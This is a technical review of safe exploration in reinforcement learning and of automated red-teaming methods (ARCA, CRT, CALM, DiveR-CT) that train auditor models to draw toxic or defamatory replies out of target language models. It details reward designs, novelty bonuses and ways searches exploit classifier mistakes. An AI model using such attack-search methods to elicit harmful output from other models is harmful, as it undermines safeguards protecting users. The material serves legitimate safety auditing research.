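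Cai and colleagues tested the method on 26 Atari games, using recorded play and 100,000 steps of new experience per game. Its mean normalised score was 3.02, 45% higher than that of earlier methods that combine recorded and new data. They also report better safety and higher returns than representative safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The game scores are weak evidence about safety, because an agent can score well without obeying any particular safety rule.

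### Why an agent that must try everything comes to harm

All of these methods begin with some knowledge of what is safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study what happens to an agent that can't rule out any environment a computer could simulate in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Such an environment may never restart, and its rules may depend on everything that has happened so far.

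Let V^π(h) be the discounted reward that policy π can expect after the history h, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

where h_t is the history up to step t. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only needs the average of this gap over time to approach zero. Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent stuck in a pit with no way out meets them easily, because no other policy would do any better.

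The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent can't get closer and closer to receiving the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to recognisable situations in which a certain behaviour would, with at least some fixed probability, cause the event within a fixed number of steps. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, because opportunities for the event may continue, but not at a steady rate.

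If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has ways to destroy itself. They acknowledge that destruction can also become inaccessible for reasons other than real incapacitation. If someone builds a fence around the only pit, for example, the agent can no longer fall in, but it has lost nothing useful.

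The proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose a robot keeps passing a ravine and has jumped across it five times. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the sixth jump, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The robot can't tell from its experience which environment it is in. If it never jumps again, then in the second environment it keeps missing a chance at a value of 1, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never closes and it isn't asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to jump a sixth time, and the same argument applies to every later jump.

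If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The theorem gives no timescale for harm, so an agent with a short working life might never come to any.

An agent can avoid this outcome by deciding that further exploration isn't worth it. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never switches to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If it still gives 0 at step 100, another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop. Stopping is sensible, but the agent is not asymptotically optimal because it will miss the higher reward if the switch happens at step 1,000.

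### How safe methods avoid the theorem

The safe methods consider fewer environments, use outside knowledge or promise less than optimal behaviour in every environment. Most do all three:

| Method | Environments considered | Outside knowledge | Performance promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Smooth, unchanging dynamics | Safe starting policies | Near the best that safe expansion can reach |
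| SBSRL | Smooth, unchanging dynamics | A rough model and a policy safe under all its errors | Near the best of the policies connected to the starting ones |
| SOOPER | Smooth, unchanging dynamics | A cautious policy | Average loss shrinks towards zero |
| Murali and colleagues' method | Finite map with known movements | Safe starting cells and how fast safety changes | Near the best that safe exploration can reach |
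| *Guardian* | Unchanging rules | A correct safety rule | Best of the allowed actions |
| Mentee | Any that a computer could simulate | A trustworthy mentor | At least as good as the mentor |

ActSafe assumes that the environment's dynamics are fixed and the reward function is known. Under these assumptions, the environment can't suddenly become perfect after the sixth jump, so the agent has no reason to keep jumping. Episodes also restart, which makes many mistakes recoverable. Cohen and colleagues warn that much of reinforcement learning relies on a stronger assumption, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that this assumption excludes real danger.

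Smoothness is a plausible assumption for the speed of a cart but less so for a cliff edge. A cost of 1 for every collision also jumps at contact, so strictly speaking it doesn't satisfy ActSafe's assumptions. In tasks with such costs, the evidence for safety comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

An agent that stays safe while learning may miss safe policies that it can reach only by passing through unsafe ones. Suppose the robot on the corner wobbles dangerously at 4 to 5 metres per second above its starting speed, but is stable again at 6 metres per second above it. ActSafe may never discover that the higher speed is safe, because it can't safely collect data in between. SBSRL's guarantee likewise leaves out such policies. SOOPER is guaranteed to approach the best safe policy, but only if its strong assumption about the cautious policy holds.

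Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, assumes nothing about its environment except that a computer could simulate it. It leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or another program and doesn't have to be an expert. The agent is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more from the result. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of asking falls to zero over time, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

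Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. The comparison favours Mentee because the other agents had no mentor to show them a safe path. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the agent can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

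## How did curiosity-driven auditing of language models work?

Auditing a language model means searching for inputs on which it misbehaves. In curiosity-driven auditing, one language model (the auditor) learns to write prompts that lead another (the target) to produce harmful or sensitive text. The auditor earns a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones, because without it the auditor tends to repeat its first success. The bonus made the search more varied and, in several tests, more successful. But the early methods constrained the search only weakly. They used fixed penalties to keep prompts close to natural language, which let some garbled prompts through, and their measures of harm sometimes counted harmless replies as harmful.

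### Auditing as a search problem

Developers can filter a model's output after release, but a filter also blocks some harmless text and takes time to run. An audit looks for failures before release. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, write it as a search over prompts x and outputs o:

maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

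Here f(x) is the target's output when it always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The auditing objective φ scores how well a pair matches the behaviour the audit is meant to find. One objective is 1 if the output is a particular name and 0 otherwise. Another is high when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a toxic output, and a third is high when a French prompt gets an English continuation.

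Successful pairs are rare, so almost all attempts receive no reward, as in a large maze with a distant exit. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts.

ARCA, the search algorithm of Jones and colleagues, changes one token at a time. It ranks every token in the vocabulary using the target's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the score. It then calculates the exact scores of the top few and keeps the best one. ARCA can also change tokens in the output, so it can choose a toxic output and look for a prompt that leads to it.

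Gradient methods can't optimize the condition f(x) = o directly, because the target's choice of token changes abruptly. ARCA instead adds a weighted reward for log p(o | x), where p(o | x) is the probability the target assigns to output o given x. If this probability is above one half, the condition must hold, because the output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each token's probability must therefore also be above one half, which makes that token the most likely choice.

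### The price of readable prompts

The prompts that ARCA found were often gibberish. To make them more natural, Jones and colleagues fixed the first few words in some runs and added a fluency term, which is the average of

log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

over the prompt's tokens after the first. This is high when the target finds each token likely, given the tokens before it. If each token has a probability of 0.1, the average is −2.3. If each has a probability of 0.0001, it is −9.2. With a weight of 0.5 on the fluency term, the second prompt starts about 3.5 points behind, so the search picks it only if it makes the desired output much more likely.

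The fluency term corresponds to a fixed penalty in control tasks, and the fixed opening corresponds to a filter. Jones and colleagues tried several weights between 0 and 1 instead of requiring a minimum level of fluency.

One of their tests gives an idea of how much the success rate falls when prompts have to be more readable. ARCA had to find prompts that led to the names of the 100 US senators then in office. Many nonsensical results were lists of capitalised words, so Jones and colleagues also ran the search with lowercase tokens only. The average success rate fell from 72% to 55% on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters, and from 58% to 41% on GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

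Measuring harm was also difficult. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity, ARCA found nontoxic text that the network rated as toxic. They switched to a simpler score that adds up how toxic each token is on its own. This score is harder to exploit, but it doesn't account for context.

ARCA needs access to the target's internal calculations, which companies usually withhold when they offer a model as an online service. An auditor can partly get around this by searching for prompts on one model and trying them on another. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 100 prompts that had led the smaller GPT-2 to toxic comments, and GPT-3 produced toxic text for 20% of them. They left black-box auditing, which uses only a model's prompts and replies, as an open problem.

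### Why a trained auditor repeats itself

Reinforcement learning suits black-box auditing because it needs only a reward for each attempt. The auditor is the agent, its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. The extrinsic reward arrives after the target has replied. Perez and colleagues trained auditors this way in 2022. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the objective as

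maximise R(y) − βD_KL(π‖π_ref)

R(y) measures how unwanted the target's reply y is, π is the auditor, and π_ref is the same model before this training. The KL penalty, with its fixed weight β, is meant to keep the prompts close to natural language.

The penalty does little to keep the prompts varied. In theory, the best auditor for this objective chooses each prompt x with a probability proportional to

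π_ref(x) exp(R/β)

where R is the prompt's expected reward. Hong and colleagues used β = 0.001. Suppose two prompts are equally likely under π_ref and have rewards of 0.90 and 0.89. The best auditor picks the first e¹⁰ times as often as the second, or about 22,000 times. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but it pushes the auditor towards a single prompt even when many others work almost as well.

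A larger β spreads the choice more evenly but brings back useless prompts. At β = 0.1, the auditor picks the first prompt only about 1.1 times as often as the second, but it picks a prompt with a reward of 0.9 only about 8,100 times as often as one with no reward. If one natural prompt in a million is effective, fewer than 1% of the auditor's prompts will be. Hong and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments, where raising β made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no value made them both varied and effective.

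### Curiosity-driven red teaming

The solution of Hong and colleagues, curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), pays the auditor for new prompts. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In its fullest form, CRT's objective is

maximise R(y) + G(x) − βD_KL(π‖π_ref) − α log π(x) + τ₁B₁(x) + τ₂B₂(x)

B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards that compare the prompt with all the prompts the auditor has written during training. B₁ is lower when the prompt shares more short runs of words with them, and B₂ is lower when its meaning is closer to theirs, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. The novelty signal can weaken as the collection of prompts grows. The term with α is an entropy bonus that encourages random choices. G is a gibberish penalty, equal to minus a detector's estimate of the probability that the prompt is gibberish. Hong and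 colleagues used this penalty only in the tests where the target had to follow instructions.

Both novelty rewards and the gibberish penalty had a weight of 1. Suppose three prompts have these scores, leaving out the KL and entropy terms:

| Prompt | R | G | B₁ | B₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of an earlier success | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| New, sensible prompt | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
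| New gibberish | 0.9 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The new, sensible prompt gets a higher reward than the repeat, even though its toxicity score is lower. But gibberish also gets a higher reward than the repeat, because it is unlike anything the auditor has written. It would outscore the sensible prompt too if that prompt's toxicity score were below 0.5. The penalty therefore discourages gibberish but doesn't rule it out. In practice the penalty worked fairly well. Hong and colleagues found it easy to satisfy, and most of the generated prompts passed the detector.

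### What CRT found

Hong and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the auditor. In the first test, the auditor received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, then another GPT-2 model continued the text. CRT produced toxic continuations about as often as plain reinforcement learning did, but with much more variety in wording and meaning.

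The second test targeted a GPT-2 model tuned to follow instructions and Dolly, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Here CRT's prompts were more effective as well as more varied than those of the other methods. Curiosity seems to have helped the auditor find hard-to-reach failures, as it does in games with rare rewards.

Choosing tokens more randomly made the prompts more varied, but far less so than CRT did, and the entropy bonus alone had only a small effect. This makes sense because an auditor can keep choosing at random among the same ten prompts without ever trying a new one. CRT's novelty rewards fall when the auditor repeats itself, which encourages it to try new prompts.

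The best-known result is from Llama-2-7B-chat, which its developers had trained on human preferences to avoid toxic replies. The model had a toxicity rate of 0% on an existing set of test prompts, but CRT found 196 prompts that led to replies its classifier rated as toxic. Each instruction test generated 40,000 prompts, so this is about one in 200 if the Llama-2 test was the same size. In a pilot study, 16 people tried 100 prompts of their own, and none got a reply with a toxicity score above 0.5.

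The number 196 probably overstates the harm. The replies that Hong and colleagues selected for the main text look like polite corrections of confused questions, yet the classifier gave them toxicity probabilities of 51% to 94%. The replies are poor answers and some contain false statements, but few readers would call them toxic. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem with neural classifiers, where the search found the classifier's mistakes as well as the target model's.

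CRT also learned to send Dolly unfinished sentences, exploiting its tendency to continue text instead of following instructions. This is a real weakness, but it reveals less about how Dolly handles ordinary requests.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning to stop the novelty rewards from dominating, and that the right weights may depend on the model and the task. They suggest EIPO as a possible solution but do not test it.

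### From simulated robots to language models

Researchers had also used curiosity to find failures in simulated robots. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, trained an adversary to find situations in which a trained agent, such as a walking robot, fails at its task. The adversary learns only from what the agent does, much as a black-box auditor learns only from a target's replies.

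Earlier adversaries explored mainly by adding random noise to their actions, which made the search slow. Zheng and colleagues added intrinsic bonuses, including one for reaching states that are rare in the policy cover. They found that a bonus could distract the adversary late in training, so they adjusted its weight with a multiplier:

τ = 1/(1 + λ)

λ rises when the newest version of the adversary does worse than the one before, and falls when it does better. CIM's rule is similar but compares the agent with its best result so far. Xiang Zheng was the lead author of both papers, and also of CALM, which applies the policy-cover bonus to language models.

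### CALM's objective

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, train an auditor without access to the target's internals. CALM is short for Curiosity-Driven Auditing for Large Language Models. The objective has three parts:

maximise J_A + τJ_I − βJ_KL

J_A is the expected audit reward, J_I is the intrinsic objective, and J_KL is the divergence from the auditor's original model. CALM has no separate gibberish penalty.

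Zheng and colleagues adapted two tasks from Jones and colleagues. In the name task, the auditor adds text to a statement about a state's senators, and the target sees only the added text. The audit reward is 1 if the target's output contains any name from a list of senators, and 0 otherwise. In the toxic-completion task, the auditor adds text to a senator's name, and the target continues the combined text. The reward is 1 only if the prompt passes a toxicity check and the output fails it.

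### A bonus for rare tokens

CALM's intrinsic objective compares the auditor's current vocabulary with its past vocabulary:

J_I = Σ √(P(s)/ρ(s))

The sum runs over all tokens s. P(s) is how often the current auditor uses token s, with later positions discounted, and ρ(s) is the token's share in the policy cover of all earlier versions of the auditor.

The bonus for a token is the amount by which J_I would rise if the auditor used that token slightly more often. Apart from a constant factor, this is

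r_I(s) = 1/√(P(s)ρ(s))

A token that makes up 1% of current use and 4% of past use has a bonus of 50, while one that makes up 0.01% of both has a bonus of 10,000.

If the auditor maximised only J_I and the policy cover stayed fixed, it would use each token in inverse proportion to its past use. With three tokens that made up 70%, 20% and 10% of past prompts, it would use them about 9%, 30% and 61% of the time. This moves the auditor away from tokens it has used often, but also towards tokens that are rare for good reason, such as odd fragments of words.

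CALM doesn't count tokens. It estimates the bonus as the product of two prediction errors, each calculated as in RND:

r_I(s) = ‖ψ₁(h) − g₁(h)‖ · ‖ψ₂(h) − g₂(h)‖

Here h is the vector that represents the token inside the auditor, g₁ and g₂ are the fixed random networks, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the predictors. The first predictor learns throughout training, so its error reflects the whole history. Zheng and colleagues reset the second predictor after each batch of prompts, so its error reflects only recent use. A familiar token with errors of 0.1 and 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.05, while an unfamiliar one with errors of 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.72.

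This bonus gives the auditor feedback on every token, whereas CRT gives novelty rewards for whole prompts. The disadvantage is that h depends only on the token itself, so scrambling a prompt leaves its total bonus unchanged if we ignore the discount. Two prompts with common words but very different meanings may both get small bonuses, while a meaningless string of rare fragments gets a large one.

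### The training loop

Each round of CALM's training has five steps:

1. The auditor receives a starting text and writes a prompt of fixed length, one token at a time.
2. The target replies to the prompt.
3. The program calculates the audit reward from the prompt and the reply.
4. It calculates the intrinsic bonus for each token in the prompt.
5. PPO, the training algorithm also used in EIPO and CRT, updates the auditor to make choices with higher than expected reward more likely.

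Zheng and colleagues used GPT-2 as the auditor and trained only its last two layers, on a single graphics card. The four targets were GPT-2 and three larger models, Dolly-2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The results show that a small auditor can find failures in a much larger target, but all four targets are small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

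### What CALM found

On the name task, CALM and plain reinforcement learning both learned to draw out senators' names. Zheng and colleagues report that CALM covered more of the list overall and that its coverage varied less, especially with Llama-3-8B. Some of the targets' replies had factual errors, such as placing a senator in the wrong state or listing a former senator as current.

CALM had a much larger advantage on toxic completion. With Llama-3-8B as the target, it reached a 50% success rate after about 10,000 queries and over 80% after about 15,000. It beat plain reinforcement learning and CRT by more than 35% with GPT-2 as the target and more than 50% with Llama-3-8B, though Zheng and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points. CRT did worse than plain reinforcement learning, which they attribute to CRT's sentence-level novelty rewards.

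These results are good evidence that a token-level bonus can speed up the search. They are weaker evidence that CALM finds many different failures, because the success rate is the share of prompts that earned the audit reward, and an auditor could reach 80% by repeating a few prompts. Zheng and colleagues measured variety only on the name task, by counting how many different names the auditor drew out.

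The comparison with CRT may also be a little unfair. Hong and colleagues had warned that CRT's weights may need tuning for each task, and they designed it for a toxicity score between 0 and 1, whereas CALM's reward is all-or-nothing. Zheng and colleagues also left out other black-box search methods, such as evolutionary algorithms, but say they will compare them in future work.

### A word list as the judge of harm

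All three methods need some measure of toxicity and some way to keep prompts readable:

| Method | Protection against garbled prompts | Weight | Test for toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | Fluency term and fixed opening words | Several values from 0 to 1 | A score for each token |
| CRT | KL penalty and, in some tests, a gibberish penalty | 0.001 and 1 | A neural classifier |
| CALM | KL penalty | Not stated | A list of words |

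CALM counts a text as toxic if it contains any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Zheng and colleagues took the list from the code-sharing site GitHub, and cite its more than 2,900 "stars" (users' bookmarks) as a sign that people accept it. They had good reason to avoid a neural classifier, since both earlier methods had problems with one. A word list is transparent, and an auditor can't fool it with subtle changes that leave a listed word in place.

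However, the list doesn't account for a sentence's meaning, so it misses a false accusation in polite language and flags a factual news report about a sexual offence. One of Zheng and colleagues' example completions mentions sexual offences without accusing the senator of any.

The check on prompts has the same weakness. The audit reward requires a non-toxic prompt because a failure is more surprising when the user did nothing to provoke it. But the printed prompts for this task pair a senator's name with a damaging premise, such as a conviction or a series of accusations, and pass the check because they contain no listed word. The target then continues a story the auditor began. This is still a failure if the output is defamatory, but a less surprising one.

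The check also applies only to the audit reward. A prompt that fails it gets no audit reward but still gets its novelty bonus, so the objective doesn't strictly forbid toxic prompts.

CALM's reward for the name task allows the prompt and output to share tokens, and in one of the paper's printed examples the target repeats a surname from the prompt. Jones and colleagues prohibited shared tokens because otherwise the search could succeed by having the target copy a name.

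### Garbled prompts despite the KL penalty

Three of the four prompts that Zheng and colleagues print for the name task are garbled to some degree, with loosely connected words, words run together and a long string that isn't a word. The KL penalty was supposed to prevent this.

A fixed KL penalty is easy to outweigh. Suppose the original model would choose a token with probability 0.0001, and the trained auditor always chooses it. The divergence at that step is log 10,000, about 9.2. At CRT's weight of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.009. With τ = 10, the token's bonus needs to be only about 0.001 higher than an ordinary token's to offset this. If the KL weight were a hundred times larger, a difference of about 0.1 would be enough. CALM's KL weight may be different, but the same trade-off exists at any fixed weight.

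The size of τ is also hard to interpret. CALM's bonus has the same arbitrary units as RND's, so how much novelty counts relative to a successful audit depends on the average bonus as well as τ. With τ = 10 and an average bonus of 0.01 per token, an eight-token prompt earns 0.8 for novelty, slightly less than the audit reward of 1. If the average is 0.1, it earns 8, and novelty dominates. The balance shifts during training as the first predictor improves.

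Zheng and colleagues set the bonus weight τ to 10 in the main experiments and to 100 in an extra test on the name task with Llama-3-8B. At the higher weight, the auditor still improved at the task and kept finding new names, while its outputs gradually became less varied. This suggests the method can still work with a large bonus. But two values on one task aren't enough to establish a safe range, and the test did not measure whether the prompts became harder to read.

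Keeping τ fixed is surprising because Zheng had already published adaptive rules in the adversarial-policy paper and in CIM. Either rule could have reduced the bonus when it started to lower the audit success rate. But both rules respond only to a drop in task reward, so they would not have solved the problem of garbled prompts. A garbled prompt that elicits a senator's name earns the full audit reward, so λ would not rise.

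## Can audit prompts be held to thresholds for harm and fluency?

CRT and CALM reward an auditor for drawing out harmful replies and subtract a fixed penalty for unnatural prompts. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the auditor to maximise novelty, while the harmfulness of the replies and the fluency of the prompts only have to pass thresholds. This made prompts more varied at the same success rate, and made the success rate easier to set. But the thresholds hold only on average, and they depend on classifiers that make mistakes.

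### Novelty as the goal, harm as a condition

DiveR-CT keeps CRT's rewards for new wording (B₁) and new meaning (B₂), as well as its KL and entropy terms. It moves harm and fluency into threshold constraints:

maximise τ₁B₁(x) + τ₂B₂(x) − βD_KL(π‖π_ref) − α log π(x)

subject to T(π) ≥ 0.7 and N(π) ≤ 0.1

T is the average probability, according to a classifier, that the target's reply is toxic. N is the average probability, according to a gibberish detector, that the prompt is not clean text. Zhao and colleagues tried toxicity thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and kept the gibberish limit at 0.1. (Their printed formula for the gibberish cost is never positive, so it could not exceed this limit. Their list of settings calls the cost "not clean", which fits.)

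Each constraint has its own multiplier. Writing R for the whole first line, the auditor maximises

R + λ_T(T − 0.7) − λ_N(N − 0.1)

After each batch of prompts, the program measures the violation v, which is 0.7 − T for toxicity and N − 0.1 for gibberish. Leaving out a small momentum term and an upper cap, the update for each multiplier is

λ ← λ × exp(0.2λv)

Both multipliers start at 1. Suppose the first batch misses the toxicity threshold but has little gibberish, and the second batch does the reverse:

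| Batch | T | New λ_T | N | New λ_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.30 | 1.03 |

The steps are small here, but they grow with λ, because λ also appears inside the exponential. At λ_T = 5, the same shortfall of 0.2 would raise the multiplier to 6.1. An untrained auditor gets almost no toxic replies, so its shortfall is close to 0.7, and λ_T rises from 1 to above 10 in eight updates. The multiplier did rise quickly to its cap at the start of training, and it stayed above the plotted range for roughly the first 200 steps.

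The program also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ_T + λ_N. Novelty therefore has a third of the total weight when both multipliers are 1, but a twelfth when λ_T is 10 and λ_N is 1. The auditor first learns to get toxic replies, and novelty counts for more once it can.

### Why a score of 0.96 need not beat 0.83

Zhao and colleagues argue that auditors have little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83. Developers would want to know about both. The score often measures the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the harm, and a person might find the lower-scoring reply worse.

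Suppose a familiar prompt has a toxicity score of 0.96 and a total novelty reward of −0.6, while a newer one has 0.83 and −0.5. With CRT's toxicity weight of 1, the totals are 0.36 and 0.33, so the familiar prompt earns more reward. If both toxicity scores pass a threshold and count equally, the newer prompt earns more. The auditor also gains less from exploiting the classifier, since the easiest way to raise a score from 0.83 to 0.96 may be to find wording that the classifier overrates.

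DiveR-CT only approximates this, because its constraint applies to the average score. A reply that scores 0.96 still raises the average more than one that scores 0.83, and the auditor is trained to favor the newer prompt only if λ_T is below about 0.77. In effect, DiveR-CT adjusts the weight on toxicity automatically, and that weight becomes small only when the auditor can easily meet the threshold.

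An auditor rewarded equally for every success can still produce less varied prompts over time. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter auditor with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. After 24 updates in each of three runs, the variety among prompts for the same harmful goal had fallen to 61–63% of its original level, while success against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. This auditor had no novelty bonus, and every increase in its success rate earned more reward. Under DiveR-CT, further success becomes less valuable once the average passes the threshold.

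Another option is to sample a range of prompts rather than look for the best one. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) builds on generative flow networks, which learn to sample each output with a probability proportional to its reward. In the simplest version, two prompts with rewards of 0.96 and 0.83 would come up 54% and 46% of the time.

### Novelty rewards that go stale

CRT bases its reward for new meaning on the average cosine similarity between a prompt's vector and those of all past prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. As the history grows, each new prompt has less effect on the average. Zhao and colleagues show that after t earlier prompts, nearly repeating the last one can lower the reward by at most about 2/(t + 1), which is 0.00002 after 100,000 prompts. An auditor that finds one unusual prompt can therefore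 repeat it many times and still receive almost the same novelty reward.

DiveR-CT compares the prompt only with its k nearest neighbours in the history:

B₂(x) = −(1/k) Σ cos(x, x_j)

where x₁ to x_k are the most similar past prompts and k is 16.

In two dimensions, suppose 90 past prompts point east and 10 point west. West was once an outlier, but the auditor has already repeated it ten times. It can now write another western prompt or try north, where it has never been. With k = 4, the two rewards are:

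| Next prompt | Average over all past prompts | Four nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| West again | 0.8 | −1 |
| North | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over all past prompts scores west as newer than north because most of those prompts point east. North would score as equally new only after 90 western prompts, or after 90,000 if the history held 90,000 eastern prompts. With nearest neighbours, west and north score equally after two western prompts, and north scores higher after three.

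### More variety at the same success rate

A method can produce more unusual prompts if fewer of them have to get toxic replies, so a fair comparison needs matched success rates. Zhao and colleagues lowered CRT's toxicity weight until its success rate was close to DiveR-CT's at each threshold. A prompt succeeded if the classifier gave the reply a toxicity probability above 0.5. The auditor and the target were both copies of a GPT-2 model tuned to follow instructions, and each method had three runs of 512,000 prompts.

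| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Distance in meaning | Share of distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| CRT, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| CRT, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
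| CRT, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The last column comes from the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different prompts a sample contains. A value of 0.110 means about 110 distinct meanings in a sample of 1,000. DiveR-CT beats CRT most clearly on this score, by 45% to 54%. Some of the other differences, including the one for distance in meaning at the highest success rate, are no larger than the reported errors. CRT was slightly ahead on one measure in the appendix, with 67.3% of its three-word sequences distinct at the middle success rate, compared with 64.8% for DiveR-CT.

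The success rate was also easier to control with DiveR-CT. Its rates were within about three percentage points of its thresholds, with standard errors below one point. CRT's standard errors were between 1.3 and 5.5 points, and nobody could have known beforehand that a weight of 0.4 would give a success rate of 69%.

Both the harm threshold and the nearest-neighbour reward seem to contribute to DiveR-CT's variety. When Zhao and colleagues added the nearest-neighbour reward to CRT, its share of distinct meanings rose from 0.083 to 0.102 at a similar success rate, still below DiveR-CT's 0.128. When they had DiveR-CT compare each prompt with the whole history, distance in meaning rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but the other three measures of variety fell.

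Replacing the fluency threshold with a fixed penalty lowered the share of distinct meanings only from 0.123 to 0.120, well within the error. A threshold may still be easier to interpret, but this test gives almost no evidence that it improves the search.

### Checking with a second classifier

If an auditor has learned to exploit its training classifier, its success rate should drop when a different classifier scores the same replies. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on all the prompts from training. Plain reinforcement learning had a much lower success rate on the second classifier, and the drop was larger for methods that aimed for more toxicity. At each of the three toxicity levels, DiveR-CT had a higher success rate than CRT on the second classifier and about the same rate on the first. At the lowest level, the success rate was higher on the second classifier than on the first.

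This supports the idea that thresholds reduce pressure on the classifier. However, Zhao and colleagues name different models as the second classifier in the main text and the appendix, and the one in the main text is for Danish. If they used the Danish model on English replies, the result means very little. Even with a suitable model, two classifiers can make the same mistake, and nobody checked the success rates against human judgement.

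Changing the training classifier also changed which prompts the auditor found. With Llama Guard 2, a newer model that covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT's share of distinct meanings was 0.110, compared with 0.070 for CRT at a similar success rate. DiveR-CT also found prompts about breaking into computer systems, which it had not found with the original classifier and which neither baseline found with Llama Guard 2.

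### Safety tuning and stronger targets

Varied prompts are useful if they help developers fix the target. Zhao and colleagues paired successful prompts with standard refusals and mixed them with twice as many ordinary instructions. They tuned the original GPT-2 target on this mixture and tested it on three collections of harmful prompts. Targets tuned on DiveR-CT's prompts were more robust than those tuned on CRT's, which did better than those tuned on prompts from plain reinforcement learning. Scores on four general benchmarks mostly didn't fall, but these benchmarks don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

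In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) later repeated this tuning with prompts chosen to cover more topics, and the tuned model's refusal rate was on average 25% higher than with DiveR-CT's prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also used 384,000 prompts per run to audit Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had trained them to avoid harmful replies. CRT's success rate dropped sharply when they kept its toxicity weight at 1. Toxic replies were much harder to get from these models, so the auditor could earn more reward by varying its prompts. On both models, DiveR-CT with a threshold of 0.6 had a higher success rate than CRT and produced more varied prompts.

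A multiplier should have this effect, since λ_T rises when attacks on the target fail. But the comparison is less even than the one on GPT-2, because Zhao and colleagues chose DiveR-CT's threshold to match the success rate of plain reinforcement learning but left CRT's weight unchanged. With a higher weight, CRT might have kept more of its success rate.

Some of these successes did not expose real failures. The printed examples from Llama-3 include three polite refusals to supply pictures, found by plain reinforcement learning, with toxicity scores of 64% to 83%. One of DiveR-CT's own examples from Llama-2 is a sarcastic remark about zombies that scored 99%. A threshold reduces the reward for pushing a score higher, but a response wrongly scored at 99% still meets it, just as a correctly scored one does.

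### What an average lets through

Like the safety budgets for robots, these thresholds limit only averages. Seven replies with a toxicity score of 1 and three with a score of 0 exactly meet a threshold of 0.7. The gibberish limit allows one prompt in ten to be complete nonsense. If half of the prompts succeed and all the nonsense is among them, a fifth of the successful prompts are nonsense, yet both averages can still meet their thresholds.

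Zhao and colleagues chose averages because enforcing a constraint on every prompt is much harder. An audit can also tolerate individual violations better than a robot can, because developers can discard bad prompts afterwards. A filter would remove the nonsense in this example, but the auditor would still have wasted part of its budget on it.

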